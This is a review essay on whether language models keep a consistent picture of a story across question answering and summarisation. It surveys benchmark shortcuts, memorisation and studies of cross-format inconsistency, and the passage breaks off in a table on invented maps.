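Some existing datasets would make linked tasks fairly easy to build. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired writers to summarise science fiction stories, many of which also appear in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions. The two teams coordinated which stories to reserve for testing, but Wang and colleagues left using the questions to evaluate summaries for future work. In NarrativeQA, the questions and summaries are more closely linked, because Kočiský and colleagues had workers write the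 questions from plot summaries. Every question is therefore about something in the reference summary, though a model's own summary may leave it out.

### How omission shrinks the overlap

A model answering a question has to commit to a particular fact, but in a summary it can choose which facts to mention, and any fact it omits can't be compared across the two tasks. The summary alone doesn't show whether the omission was sensible or whether the model would have made a mistake if it had been more specific.

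Summaries can omit much of a story. In *STAGE*, models received one full scene at a time, and their summaries covered 54% to 78% of the reference events. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 16 novels in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. Each model received a whole novel and wrote summaries in response to queries about particular passages. For queries about the plot, the summaries included 77% to 95% of the main themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting points and only 15% to 38% of the details. Newer models may include more, but a summary much shorter than the novel has to leave out most of the details.

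People also differ in what they choose to include. When Wang and colleagues had several writers answer the same question about a story, two answers shared 33% of their distinct words on average, compared with 20% for answers about two different stories. This word overlap probably understates how much the writers agreed on what to include, since they may have expressed some of the same facts in different words.

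Before comparing a summary with a set of answers, a tester must work out which facts the summary settles. This is harder than checking a statement, because an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026). Their paper, *COVERAGE-TRACE*, used 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The best existing kind of checker they tried gave the incomplete summary the higher omission score 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method changes the fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the summary's probability under a language model. It reached 76% to 83%, but only about 60% after they corrected for its sensitivity to mere rewording.

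Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions, each about a different detail in a novel. It also writes a summary that mentions 25 of those details, all accurately. If the five wrong answers are about details in the summary, the summary contradicts five of the 25 answers about those details. If the wrong answers are about the other 75 details, the summary agrees with all 25. In both cases, the model scores 95% on the questions and its summary contains no errors.

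## How a model can answer questions and summarise without representing the whole story

The second premise is that a model can do each task without representing the whole story. Researchers can test this by withholding most of the story. If a model still answers questions about a novel correctly when given only one passage, or none of the text, its correct answers are weak evidence that it represents the whole story.

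These experiments show that a good score does little to prove a model has represented the whole story, but they don't show that it hasn't. Someone who has read Mara's story carefully might answer a question by glancing back at one sentence, and a model with the full text in its prompt may do more with it than the question requires.

### Finding the one passage that holds the answer

A model can work out where Mara's letter is at the end from just two consecutive sentences, in which Tomas finds it and then moves it to his coat. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the letter, why Mara went out or what she expects to find when she comes home. If the story were a scene in a long novel, the task would mostly be to find those two sentences.

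In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can answer questions from several tests without the whole book. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o about 100 questions from each test. It answered them with no text from the book, with twenty passages that a search program had picked using both the question and the correct answer, and with only the most useful of those twenty. Besides ∞Bench and NarrativeQA, the tests included DetectiveQA, which has multiple-choice questions on detective novels, and NoCha, in which a model judges whether claims about a novel are true.

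| Test | Random guessing | No book | Best passage | Twenty passages | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench (multiple choice) | 25 | 77 | 84 | 85 | near 100 |
| NarrativeQA | 7 | 36 | 33 | 36 | 64 |
| DetectiveQA | 25 | 51 | 55 | 73 | 94 |
| NoCha (public part) | 50 | 80 | 57 | 74 | 97 |

NarrativeQA has free-form answers, so its scores are not comparable with the others. With samples this small, a difference of a few points means little.

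On ∞Bench and NarrativeQA, one passage was about as useful as twenty for answering questions. This shows that most of these questions need no more than one passage, even though the books run to hundreds of pages. However, the search program used the right answer to find the passage, so the result doesn't show that a model could have found it by itself.

Older reading tests had the same weakness. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of the questions in SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles, can be answered from a single sentence. Other researchers found that one paragraph was enough to answer questions meant to require combining several.

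Sugawara and colleagues give an example from a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A reader can answer the question "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" just by looking for the name of a place, even though the question seems to require understanding that climbing out of the window was an escape.

### Guessing from the question

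Some questions contain enough clues to answer them without the story. Anyone can answer "What did Mara go out to buy so that she could post her letter?" with "a stamp", because people put stamps on letters. Multiple choice makes guessing even easier. If a model must choose whether Tomas comes into a room for a pen, a ladder or a glass of milk, and it knows only that the room has a desk, it will choose the pen.

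Sugawara and colleagues list several studies in which models answered questions without representing the whole story. Some models did well on popular datasets when they saw only the questions and never the passages. Models trained on SQuAD often gave the same answer after researchers deleted part of the question. In another analysis, a program solved large parts of twelve datasets by using the first few words of each question and looking for text that resembled the rest.

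They suggest checking questions by removing something from the text and seeing whether people can still answer. In Mara's story, a tester could blank out "it" in "He moves it to the pocket of his coat". If people still say that the letter is in the coat, the question doesn't test whether a reader knows what "it" refers to.

### Recalling a famous book

Suppose Mara's story were a classic. Its plot would appear many times in a model's training data, in study guides and reviews as well as in the story itself, so the model could answer that the letter ends up in Tomas's coat without using the story text in its prompt. If a tester changed the story so that Tomas drops the letter down a well and the model still answered "the coat", it would be relying on what it memorised in training.

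GPT-4o's scores with no book suggest that this happens a lot. It got 80% on NoCha and 77% on ∞Bench, even though ∞Bench changes the names of key characters. These figures mix recall with guessing, since a model without the book may pick the most likely option. They also change how we should interpret the 84% that GPT-4o got with one passage from ∞Bench, because it could answer most of those questions correctly without the passage. NoCha used recently published novels to prevent recall, but Yu and colleagues point out that such books soon end up in training data.

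Models can summarise from memory too. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. With the full text, about 5% of sentences matched no chapter. With only the title and author, 23% matched none, so roughly three quarters still described something in the novel, if the matching is right. The matching was fairly accurate when the researchers checked it against human judgments.

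Recall is odd support for the second premise. It shows that a score doesn't measure reading, but a model that knows *Kim* or *Carmilla* from training might well have a coherent representation of the whole plot. It lacks, or at least doesn't need, a representation built from the text it is given.

### Listing events without tracking their consequences

Here is another faulty summary of Mara's story: "Mara puts a letter in her desk and goes out for a stamp. Tomas comes in to look for a pen. When Mara comes home, her letter is in the hall." Every sentence is true, but the summary leaves out that Tomas moves the letter, so the letter seems to have left the desk by itself. A model could write this by picking out memorable events without checking whether the summary includes what the later ones depend on.

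*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes summaries that make a consistent story look contradictory by leaving something out. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, leaves out the brothers and says only that the dragon is asleep for a year and then chases the prince. Both statements are true of the story, but they seem to contradict each other without the brothers. Omissions usually don't cause this problem.

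To see how common such faults are, the researchers had several models summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and used another model to detect plot holes. The detector reported a plot hole in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the lowest rate of any model tested. It was far from reliable, and many of the plot holes it reported in the originals were probably false alarms. But the rise is still hard to dismiss, because the same kind of detector did worse on longer stories, so the summaries should have been easier to judge than the tales. Compressed writing may set off more false alarms, but the dragon summary would confuse a human reader too.

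People who check summaries line by line can still miss errors. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues collected 96 summaries that six models wrote of 32 short stories from Reddit. Three annotators compared every summary sentence with the story. They agreed almost perfectly, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

The researchers then reviewed the summaries themselves. They also asked new annotators to check possible errors suggested by GPT-4, which uncovered more mistakes but also produced false alarms. After the researchers removed the false alarms and merged all three sets of labels, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The original annotators had missed 25 of the 60 faulty ones. Mechanical Turk workers had done much worse in an earlier trial, where they judged 97% of the summaries faithful.

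Some errors concern what a character knows. In one story, a stray terrier waits for a girl who has stopped coming, and in the summary he learns that she is in hospital. In the story, only the reader can work this out, from the siren and the van. The mistake in the role-play is similar, since Mara knows something only the reader has seen.

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, compared summarising with keeping track of where characters are. They gave seven models 40 novels and asked for a summary with one sentence per chapter, the last known location of every character, and an estimate of how much time passes in the story. They had no human answers to compare with, so they had each model do the same tasks one chapter at a time, combined the results, and measured how well these agreed with the model's output for the whole novel.

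GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, scored about 0.8 out of 1 on summaries whatever the length of the novel. It scored only 0.09 to 0.27 on where characters end up, with the lowest score on the longest novels. When the models had only the title and author, their summary scores fell by about a third on average and their location scores fell almost to zero. Remembering a novel's plot apparently helped somewhat with summaries but hardly at all with locations.

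The scores measure agreement between two outputs from one model, and both could be wrong, so they don't quite support the conclusion that models can summarise a novel but can't follow its characters. The scoring formulas also differ. Summaries of unrelated passages would score about 0.27, while the location score depends partly on how far two lists overlap. Suppose a model names ten main characters when given the whole novel, and the same ten plus thirty minor ones when working by chapter. The lists then overlap by only a quarter, even if every location is right. The published version, *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026), keeps the conclusion that none of the seven models remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens, roughly 50,000 words.

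Newer models skip fewer chapters. The Wikipedia summaries that Hicke and colleagues used for comparison skipped 22% of chapters. GPT-5.4 skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while the other seven models skipped between 29% and 45%. Summaries from most of the models, including these two, focused more on the ends of novels than summaries by people did. But a summary can cover every chapter and still get the consequences of events wrong, and the study did not measure that.

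### What the questions leave out

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that so many questions allow shortcuts because of how researchers choose them. When models began to match people on reading tests, designers wrote questions that looked harder, such as ones that combine several sentences or call for common sense. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to someone who wants to be a sprinter and copies whatever exercises look difficult at the gym, without asking which muscles a sprinter needs. Some of the exercises may help.

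Their complaint is that the tests are unsystematic about content, meaning the information that a text expresses, implies or relies on. They find this fault in every common source of questions:

- **People who write questions for a test** ask about what interests them. They rarely ask whether Mara is out of the house when Tomas comes in, because it seems too obvious, although the rest of the story depends on it.
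- **Search-engine queries** come from people who had not seen the text. Researchers find a suitable document afterwards, so the questions touch only a small part of it.
- **Exams for human students** skip what any student would understand, which a machine may not.
- **Programs that generate questions** could cover a text systematically, but most of them aimed at a type of reasoning instead.

Asking harder questions doesn't solve this problem. A lawyer may need a system to work out from a client's account who had a letter and when. She needs the system to have that fact, regardless of how many steps of inference the answer took.

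Dunietz and colleagues therefore propose to decide first what a reader should understand and to write the questions afterwards. For stories, they offer a "template of understanding" with four groups of questions, which they take from psychological research on what readers attend to. Applied to Mara's story, it would cover facts like these:

- **Space:** The letter is in the desk until Tomas moves it. After that it is in his coat, which he leaves in the hall.
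- **Time:** Tomas comes in after Mara leaves, and he has moved the letter before she returns.
- **Cause:** The letter is missing from the desk at the end because Tomas moved it.
- **Motive:** Mara goes to the desk because she wants to post the letter and believes it is there.

Ideally, a system could answer such questions about every person, object and event in the story. The template is meant as a minimum and leaves out, for instance, themes and the story's message.

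The "why" questions need the most care, since people accept many different answers to them. Dunietz and colleagues treat each one as a contrast, so "Why does Mara go to the desk?" means "Why does she go to the desk rather than somewhere else?" A full answer is a chain of steps that compares what happened with the alternative. Mara expects to have the letter in her hand if she goes to the desk, but not if she goes to the kitchen. Once she has it, she can put the stamp on it and post it, which she wants to do. Each step relies either on general knowledge, such as that letters need stamps, or on a fact from the story, such as where she left the letter.

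This would expose the mistake in the role-play. If Mara had seen Tomas put the letter in his coat, she would have no reason to look for it in the desk.

They tried the idea on two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. One annotator filled in the template, and the team turned the result into 201 multiple-choice questions, 29% on space or time and 71% on cause or motive. The questions were divided into 98 groups, each containing different ways of asking for the same information. The researchers then tested XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored about 82% on RACE's own questions.

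| | XLNet | Random guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions right | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| Groups with every question right | 20% | 4% | 93% |

The fall from 82% to 37% is what we would expect from the second premise, but it could have causes other than better coverage. The team made the wrong options tempting, for example by reusing words from the relevant part of the story, so a model could choose one even if it hadn't misunderstood the plot. The test also covered only two stories and one model, XLNet, which is now seven years old, so the score doesn't show how current models would do. The argument about how to choose questions doesn't depend on that score.

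Sugawara and colleagues, who cite the template, draw on psychology to argue similarly that reading tests should target the situation model, the reader's picture of what a text describes. One way to do this is to change a detail of the passage so that the same question has a different right answer. Another is to ask about situations that nobody has described before, and fiction is better suited to this than news. A model can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" from one sentence of the princess story, but to answer "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" it needs some idea of why the escape worked.

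They add that looking inside a model would not solve the problem, because even if we understood everything the model did to answer a question, we would still have to show that the question measures comprehension.

Tests have not become much more systematic since. In *NarraBench*, Hamilton and colleagues estimated that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the narrative tasks on their list. Only 39 of the 78 benchmarks they reviewed had data that others could use. Nineteen dealt with story content, but none was a ready-made test of events and their causes, which Dunietz and colleagues had put at the centre of their template.

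The 27% figure is easy to misread. The survey left out several collections of texts with labelled events because nobody had packaged them as benchmarks, so the data for building such a test exists. The list also weights all 50 kinds of task equally, though some, such as identifying the author or publication date, have nothing to do with the story world.

### How well models score on story questions

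Critics of isolated tasks usually assume that models do well on them, and by 2025 this was true of some tests. GPT-4o answered about 85% of ∞Bench questions correctly when given twenty passages. Under the same conditions, QwQ-32B, a fairly small model that reasons step by step, reached 81% on DetectiveQA, against 94% for people. Yu and colleagues consider the public part of NoCha largely solved. On NarrativeQA, though, the best of these results was 42, against 64 for people. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so the remaining gaps should not be treated as current.

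Fiction.liveBench is a harder test of whether models can use a long text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results, it consists of 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website for amateur and professional writers. The questions require a model to follow what characters know, the order of events, and things that the story only implies. The testers cut each story to several lengths while keeping the key details, then test models on every version. If a model is right about the short version and wrong about the long one, the extra length probably caused the error.

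But this design limits what a high score can show. If a shortened version still contains everything needed for the answer, a model can answer without most of the original story. A perfect score would show that the model can find and combine the relevant details in a long text, which takes more than simple search but doesn't require representing the whole story. With 36 questions, each is worth nearly three percentage points, so small differences between models mean very little.

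### Questions that need the whole book

The second premise is too strong if it means that a model could answer any question about a story with a shortcut. On DetectiveQA, GPT-4o scored 51% with no book, 55% with the best passage and 73% with twenty passages, as we would expect if solving a murder takes clues from several chapters. NoCha shows a similar gap between one passage and twenty, but it is harder to interpret because GPT-4o did best there with no book at all. A single passage may have misled it about claims it could otherwise have judged from memory.

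Test designers have begun to distinguish questions that depend on the full text from those that depend on only part of it. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a set of tasks on many kinds of long documents, labels each question this way.

Yu and colleagues built *PRELUDE* so that a single passage would rarely be enough to answer a question. They had language models invent backstories for characters in 13 well-known books, and people who knew the books well judged whether each backstory fitted. In one backstory, the Abbé Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* goes to India as a young man, secretly studies an ancient medical text and lays the groundwork for his expertise in poisons. The annotators rejected this because he never shows such expertise. The novel never states that he lacks it, so a reader has to know his whole part in the story to judge the backstory. Because the backstories are new, a model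 can't have memorised the answers, though it may remember the books.

The researchers count 88% of cases as needing evidence from more than one place in the book. This figure seems to include every backstory that fits the book, on the grounds that ruling out a contradiction means checking all of it.

On a sample of 100 cases, people were right 82% of the time. The best-scoring model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no book in its prompt, was right 69% of the time. When the researchers read the explanations, they found that the model gave both the right answer and a sound reason in only 43% of cases, compared with 79% for people. More than a third of the model's right answers therefore came with a faulty reason, but ordinary scoring would have counted them all as correct.

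The study is good evidence that a model can answer correctly despite poor understanding. It is weaker evidence about what models can do with a whole book, because no model was given one. They worked from memory, web searches, or about forty retrieved passages.

Ahuja and colleagues did give models complete stories, though much shorter ones. To make a plot hole, they took a fact from the opening of a story and had a model rewrite the story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten version. In Mara's story, for example, she might put the letter in her desk, and Tomas might then find it on the kitchen table. Human annotators checked that each plot hole was real. The main test has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 without, averaging 731 words.

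Looking for two sentences that contradict each other doesn't work for finding errors in a story. A program that compared sentences in pairs was right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and it almost never found the actual error. Stories contain many sentences that seem to conflict but don't, because something changed between them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, judged 76% of these stories correctly, the same as a group of English students who judged a sample of them. The plot holes were new, so it could not have remembered them, and it could not have found them in any single passage, so it must have connected the opening with later events in many cases. On stories of about 2,700 words, the best model reached only 61%, though that figure may well be out of date.

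A model that spots a plot hole has combined facts from different parts of the story, at least for long enough to answer the question. It may have to combine them again for the next task, and nothing guarantees that it will do so in the same way.

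## Evidence that models contradict themselves from one task to another

The third premise is that real models contradict themselves from one task to another, as the invented one did about Mara's letter.

### The two sources cited for the claim

The January 2026 version of *STAGE* claims that models score highly despite inconsistent readings. It cites a 2025 survey of consistency research by Novikova and colleagues and a 2025 benchmark for models that read both text and images. Neither shows a high-scoring model with an inconsistent version of a story.

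Novikova and colleagues reviewed research and ran no models themselves. The two usual methods they describe are rewording a prompt and running the same prompt several times, both of which stay within one task. Researchers have used such methods on question answering, summarisation and several other tasks. It is therefore fair to conclude that inconsistency turns up in many applications, but not that a model's answers disagree with its summaries. The abstract's statement that language models "struggle to maintain reliable consistency across task- and domain-specific applications" should be read with that limit in mind. They also call for broader benchmarks that cover diverse tasks, because existing ones usually test one type of consistency or a few kinds of task.

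*Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests a different ability by asking six models to find errors planted in web pages, slides and posters. One page, for example, gives a product's brand as IKEA AB, while everything else on the page points to a company called Lorell. When the models had to describe the errors in their own words, OpenAI's o1 found 51% of the 534 errors, GPT-4o found 33%, and the four open models each found less than 18%.

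The researchers put the contradictions in this test into the pages the model reads, so a model that misses one has not contradicted itself. The score of 51% is also not high. A model that overlooks contradictions in what it reads may also overlook them in what it writes, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

It could support a better test, because every model received each page twice, once with an open question and once with a list of options. o1 scored 52% with the list. Its averages in the two formats would fit with it finding almost the same errors both times, but also with an overlap of only 4% of all the errors.

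A later version of *STAGE* drops the image benchmark. It cites the survey only for the weaker claim that models can vary across contexts while the underlying facts stay the same, which the survey supports.

### One fact in six formats

A claim with weak citations can still be true, and other researchers have asked models for the same fact in different ways. Amit Elhelo, Amir Globerson and Mor Geva did this most thoroughly in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They took 230 facts of five kinds, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, and tested each in six formats:

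- completing a sentence ("The capital city of France is")
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right answer from four options
- choosing the wrong answer from two options
- judging whether a statement is true

They wrote ten wordings for each format and averaged over them, so that one awkward phrase would not decide the result.

Their first experiment followed two models through training. Suppose a model keeps a single record of France's capital and consults it whatever the format. Once it can fill in the blank about France, it should also answer the open question about France, provided that it has learned to answer open questions at all. The researchers call this the co-emergence hypothesis. If E(*f*, *t*) is the point in training at which the model first retrieves fact *f* in format *t*, then

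E(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(E(*f*, any other format), E(*t*))

where E(*t*) is the point at which the model becomes competent in format *t*. The smaller model became competent at filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps and at open questions after 85,000. If it could fill in the blank about France at step 70,000, it should have been able to answer the open question by step 85,000. If it managed this only at step 200,000, or never, that violates the hypothesis.

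The researchers tested two versions of OLMo, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose developers have published copies saved throughout training. After removing cases that could not test the hypothesis, the researchers had 1,031 combinations of fact and format for the smaller model and 1,074 for the larger. The hypothesis failed in 47.9% of the smaller model's combinations and 50.3% of the larger model's. Changing the threshold for counting a fact as retrieved barely affected the result for the smaller model. For the larger model, the strictest threshold cut the failure rate to 33.5% but also left fewer cases to test.

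These failures cannot be explained by saying that the model lacked the fact or was wholly unable to use the format, because it had already retrieved the same fact in another format and other facts in this one.

However, these failures do not show that the finished models contradict themselves half the time. A failure means that a model learned a fact late, or never learned it, in one format. If it learned the fact late, the finished model may well answer correctly in every format. And a model that gives the right answer a low probability may not strongly favor any other answer.

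The hypothesis is also demanding. The researchers counted a model as competent in a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts that way, so it might still fail on the rest at that point. A model that kept one record of each fact but improved gradually at open questions would produce many violations.

Some formats are also easier than others. A faint association between France and Paris may be enough to pick Paris from a list that includes Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, but not enough to produce the name without a list. The results fit this explanation fairly well. When a model learned a fact in a format where it only chooses or judges an answer, the fact appeared on time in formats other than true-or-false in 3% to 42% of cases. When it learned the fact in a format where it produces the answer, the figure was 40% to 90%.

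The second experiment deals with part of this objection. If some facts are simply better known and some formats simply harder, then the probability *p* of a right answer should follow

log *p* = average + effect of the fact + effect of the format + noise

The researchers tested whether particular facts did unusually well or badly in particular formats. They found this interaction between fact and format in every saved copy of the smaller model. In the finished version, it accounted for 23% of the variation in log *p*, compared with 35% for the fact itself, 3% for the format and 39% for differences between wordings. The interaction is too large to be a side effect of wording, and it rules out the idea that each format makes all facts harder by the same factor.

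A model can show an interaction between country and question format even if it has a single record of each fact. Suppose it gives the right answer about a well-known country a probability of 0.9 on an open question and 0.95 on a multiple-choice one. For an obscure country, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The right answer is three times as probable for the well-known country on the open question but only 1.06 times as probable on the multiple-choice one, so the test would detect an interaction. This could happen because a weak record lowers the probability of a right answer more on open questions.

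For the third experiment, the researchers looked inside four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each fact in each format, they used an optimisation procedure to search for a small set of components that met three conditions:

- **Necessary:** If the researchers switch the components off, the model loses the fact in that format.
- **Sufficient:** If they replace "France" in the question with meaningless letters, and then copy in the components' activity from the original question, the answer comes back.
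- **Specific:** Neither change has much effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

They found such sets in all the models. In one test on the official languages of countries, switching off a set reduced accuracy by 29% to 89% on the set's own fact and format, and by no more than 8% on everything else. Copying the activity back restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

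Together, the three conditions rule out two broader kinds of damage. If the model had lost its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, it would have lost other facts in that format too. If it had lost everything it knows about France's language, the loss would have shown up in every format. Neither happened, so the components must do something specific to one fact in one format. They may not store the fact, though. They might only carry out the last steps in turning a shared record into one kind of answer, a possibility that belongs under the premise about internal representations.

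A more direct reason not to use this experiment as evidence of contradictory answers is that the researchers included only facts that the model already answered well in every format. The models were consistent on those facts even though they relied on partly different components, so such differences don't necessarily lead to contradictions.

The researchers also let the models reason in writing before answering. On one set of questions, about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own components reduced accuracy by 12% to 30% with written reasoning, compared with 20% to 72% when the models answered directly. Switching off another format's components reduced accuracy more with written reasoning than without it. Written reasoning apparently lets a model draw on what it has learned in several formats. Current models that reason before answering may therefore depend less on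 format, although the experiment didn't measure whether their answers agreed more often.

### The same knowledge in very different prompts

Wolfram and Schein's *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* bears more directly on the premise because it compares a finished model's answers. They studied GPT-4o's mistakes, which are more informative than its right answers for the reasons Ohmer and colleagues gave. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they changed a prompt's wording or language, but it often answered inconsistently when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. They conclude that its responses "may not reflect a single universal world model".

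This pattern should worry critics of isolated tasks, because a test that only rewords its questions would not detect it. The finding about languages differs from the result for the older GPT-3.5, which repeated only two thirds of its wrong answers in German. Agreement across languages evidently varies with the model and the questions, so other models may not share GPT-4o's pattern.

A change of style alone can change a model's answer. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, removed a fact from a Wikipedia passage and had GPT-4o fill the gap 100 times. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the passage as a bedtime story told by a mother to her child, with the same fact missing, and fill the gap another 100 times. They give three examples.

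| Missing information | Accuracy in Wikipedia style | Accuracy in bedtime story |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, university and degree subject of the composer Masayoshi Soken | 48.0% | 25.9% |
| First four albums of the singer Khalil Fong | 93.3% | 62.0% |
| Job and employer of the writer Ted Chiang's father | 78.3% | 28.5% |

In the Wikipedia passage, one response correctly described Chiang's father as a professor of mechanical engineering at Stony Brook University. In the story, another response made him an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. GPT-4o's average accuracy about Chiang differs by almost 50 points between the two tasks, so however the runs are paired, the two answers must differ in accuracy in about half the pairs.

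Bedtime stories are usually fiction, so GPT-4o may have treated the format as permission to invent details. In the rewritten passage about Chiang, the mother even pauses so that her child can imagine "what wondrous occupation" his father might have had. The prompt did ask for accurate information, but three chosen examples can't show how much of the drop comes from failing to recall facts and how much from following the conventions of a bedtime story.

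Zhou and Zhang avoid this problem in a controlled experiment. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles and simple children's stories, and hid random sequences of symbols in the text. Each sequence appeared thousands of times, but in only one of the two kinds of text. They then gave the model the beginning of a sequence in the other kind and measured how well the model could continue it.

Random symbols leave little room for invention, but the model still did worse when the surrounding text was a different kind from the text in which it had learned them. When a sequence from the stories appeared in a story, the model was almost certain of every symbol. When it appeared in an article, the model gave each correct symbol an average probability of about 98.5%, even after much longer training. At that rate, the chance of getting 200 symbols right in a row is about 5%. The model had learned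 to associate the sequences with their surroundings, so what it could recall depended on the style of the prompt.

An earlier paper, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), examines whether models have a stable enough "state of world" to write fiction. It presented several models with statements about the real world, such as whether Canadian butter had a different consistency in 2021, in four different prompts. None of the models was perfectly consistent, and they had the most trouble with controversies and misconceptions. The prompts contain no story, so they don't test whether a model keeps a story's facts consistent.

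### Comparisons that do not add up

A model can also contradict itself across several answers of the same kind, for example by placing Austin west of Boston, Boston west of Chicago, and Chicago west of Austin. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models for such contradictions about dates and the positions of American cities and states.

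They asked each model about every pair of items in both orders, which makes 380 questions for a set of 20. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one, or from one side of the map to the other. If the arrows form a loop, the answers can't all be true. The researchers then arranged the items in the order that fitted the answers well and counted the arrows that pointed backwards:

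inconsistency = backward arrows / (*N*(*N* − 1) / 2)

*N* is the number of items. The denominator is half the number of questions, because at most half the arrows ever need to be reversed. The score can slightly overstate the problem, because finding the best order takes too long for large sets.

GPT-4o scored 4.2% on one set of 20 dates, meaning about 8 of its 380 answers would have to change for the rest to all be true together. It scored 13.7% on a set of ancient dates and 0% on the cities. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, scored between 1% and 10% on the three sets of dates. Many smaller models scored above 50%.

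The method finds real contradictions without an answer key. They show that a model's answers may not fit into one timeline, which makes it less likely that the model uses a finished timeline for every answer. But every question requires the same kind of comparison, so the study doesn't show what happens when the task changes. The better models also had few contradictions to explain, and newer models may have even fewer.

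### Making something and then judging it

Changing a model's role comes closer to changing its task. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had a model produce something with a particular property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve it. In another, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed its attributes. When asked to judge this output, it denied that the example had all of them.

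The researchers ran nearly 4,000 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single valid example of their own and 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. On the test with "none of the above", GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, too close to 0 to distinguish from chance.

Random variation explains only some of this. When the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test. A model that approves of everything will often look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores don't fully separate consistency from this tendency to say yes.

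This study gives the clearest evidence of those covered here that fairly recent models contradict themselves when the task changes. The second answer is sometimes better, as when a model produces a bad example and then correctly rejects it. This is still a contradiction, because the model first presented the example as a good one.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models tended to repeat more of the errors in a collection of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. This held even after they adjusted for each model's score on medical exam questions. They estimated that a model that scored 0.2 higher for consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating an error.

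This holds only for comparisons between models. Within one model, consistency on particular concepts did not help predict where the model would make mistakes (p = 0.66). The comparison covers only ten models, and much of the difference between them comes from one test, which checks whether a model will write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. The medical errors include similar failures, such as advice that is broadly right but leaves out a safety warning. A model that accepts incomplete answers could therefore look consistent and make such errors for the same reason.

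A model can be consistent over repeated runs and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated attempts by AI agents at the same task. GPT-5 was right 86% of the time when its attempts followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 53% when they varied more. Part of this gap exists because easy tasks produce both agreement and right answers. On the hardest tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong, and the paper counts about 70% of these as genuine consistent errors.

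### How far this carries over to stories

Most of these studies test facts that a model learned in training, but the claim about story worlds is mainly about facts that the model reads in a prompt.

| Study | Where the facts come from | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | The prompt | A model's answer and an error planted in a page |
| *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* | Training | One fact in six formats |
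| Wolfram and Schein | Apparently training | Mistakes in very different prompts |
| Zhou and Zhang | Training | One missing fact in two styles of text |
| Lin and colleagues, dates and real places | Training | Many answers of one kind with each other |
| Lin and colleagues, invented map and family | The prompt | Answers and the correct relations |
| Mancoridis and Hitzig | Training, plus the model's own output in the prompt | What a model produces and how it judges it |

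There is good evidence that models up to about 2025 could give incompatible answers about facts learned in training when the prompt changed enough. The evidence for stories is much weaker. None of these studies compares a model's answers to questions about a story with its summary of the same story, and such a test still seems to be missing in late 2026.

There is good reason to expect fewer contradictions when the facts are in the prompt, because the model can use the same text for each task, whatever it has stored. A model asked to name France's capital must recall it from training, and may do so more successfully in one format than in another. But a model asked where Mara's letter is can use the sentence in which Tomas moves it to his coat, and can use that sentence again when it writes a summary.

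Putting the facts in the prompt helps less when a task requires the model to combine several statements. Lin and colleagues described an invented map in the prompt and asked where places lay relative to one another. The description took one of three forms: coordinates for every place, each place's distance and direction from one central place, or a chain that located each place from the one before. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, first for east and west and then for north and south.

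| Model | Coordinates | From one central place | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
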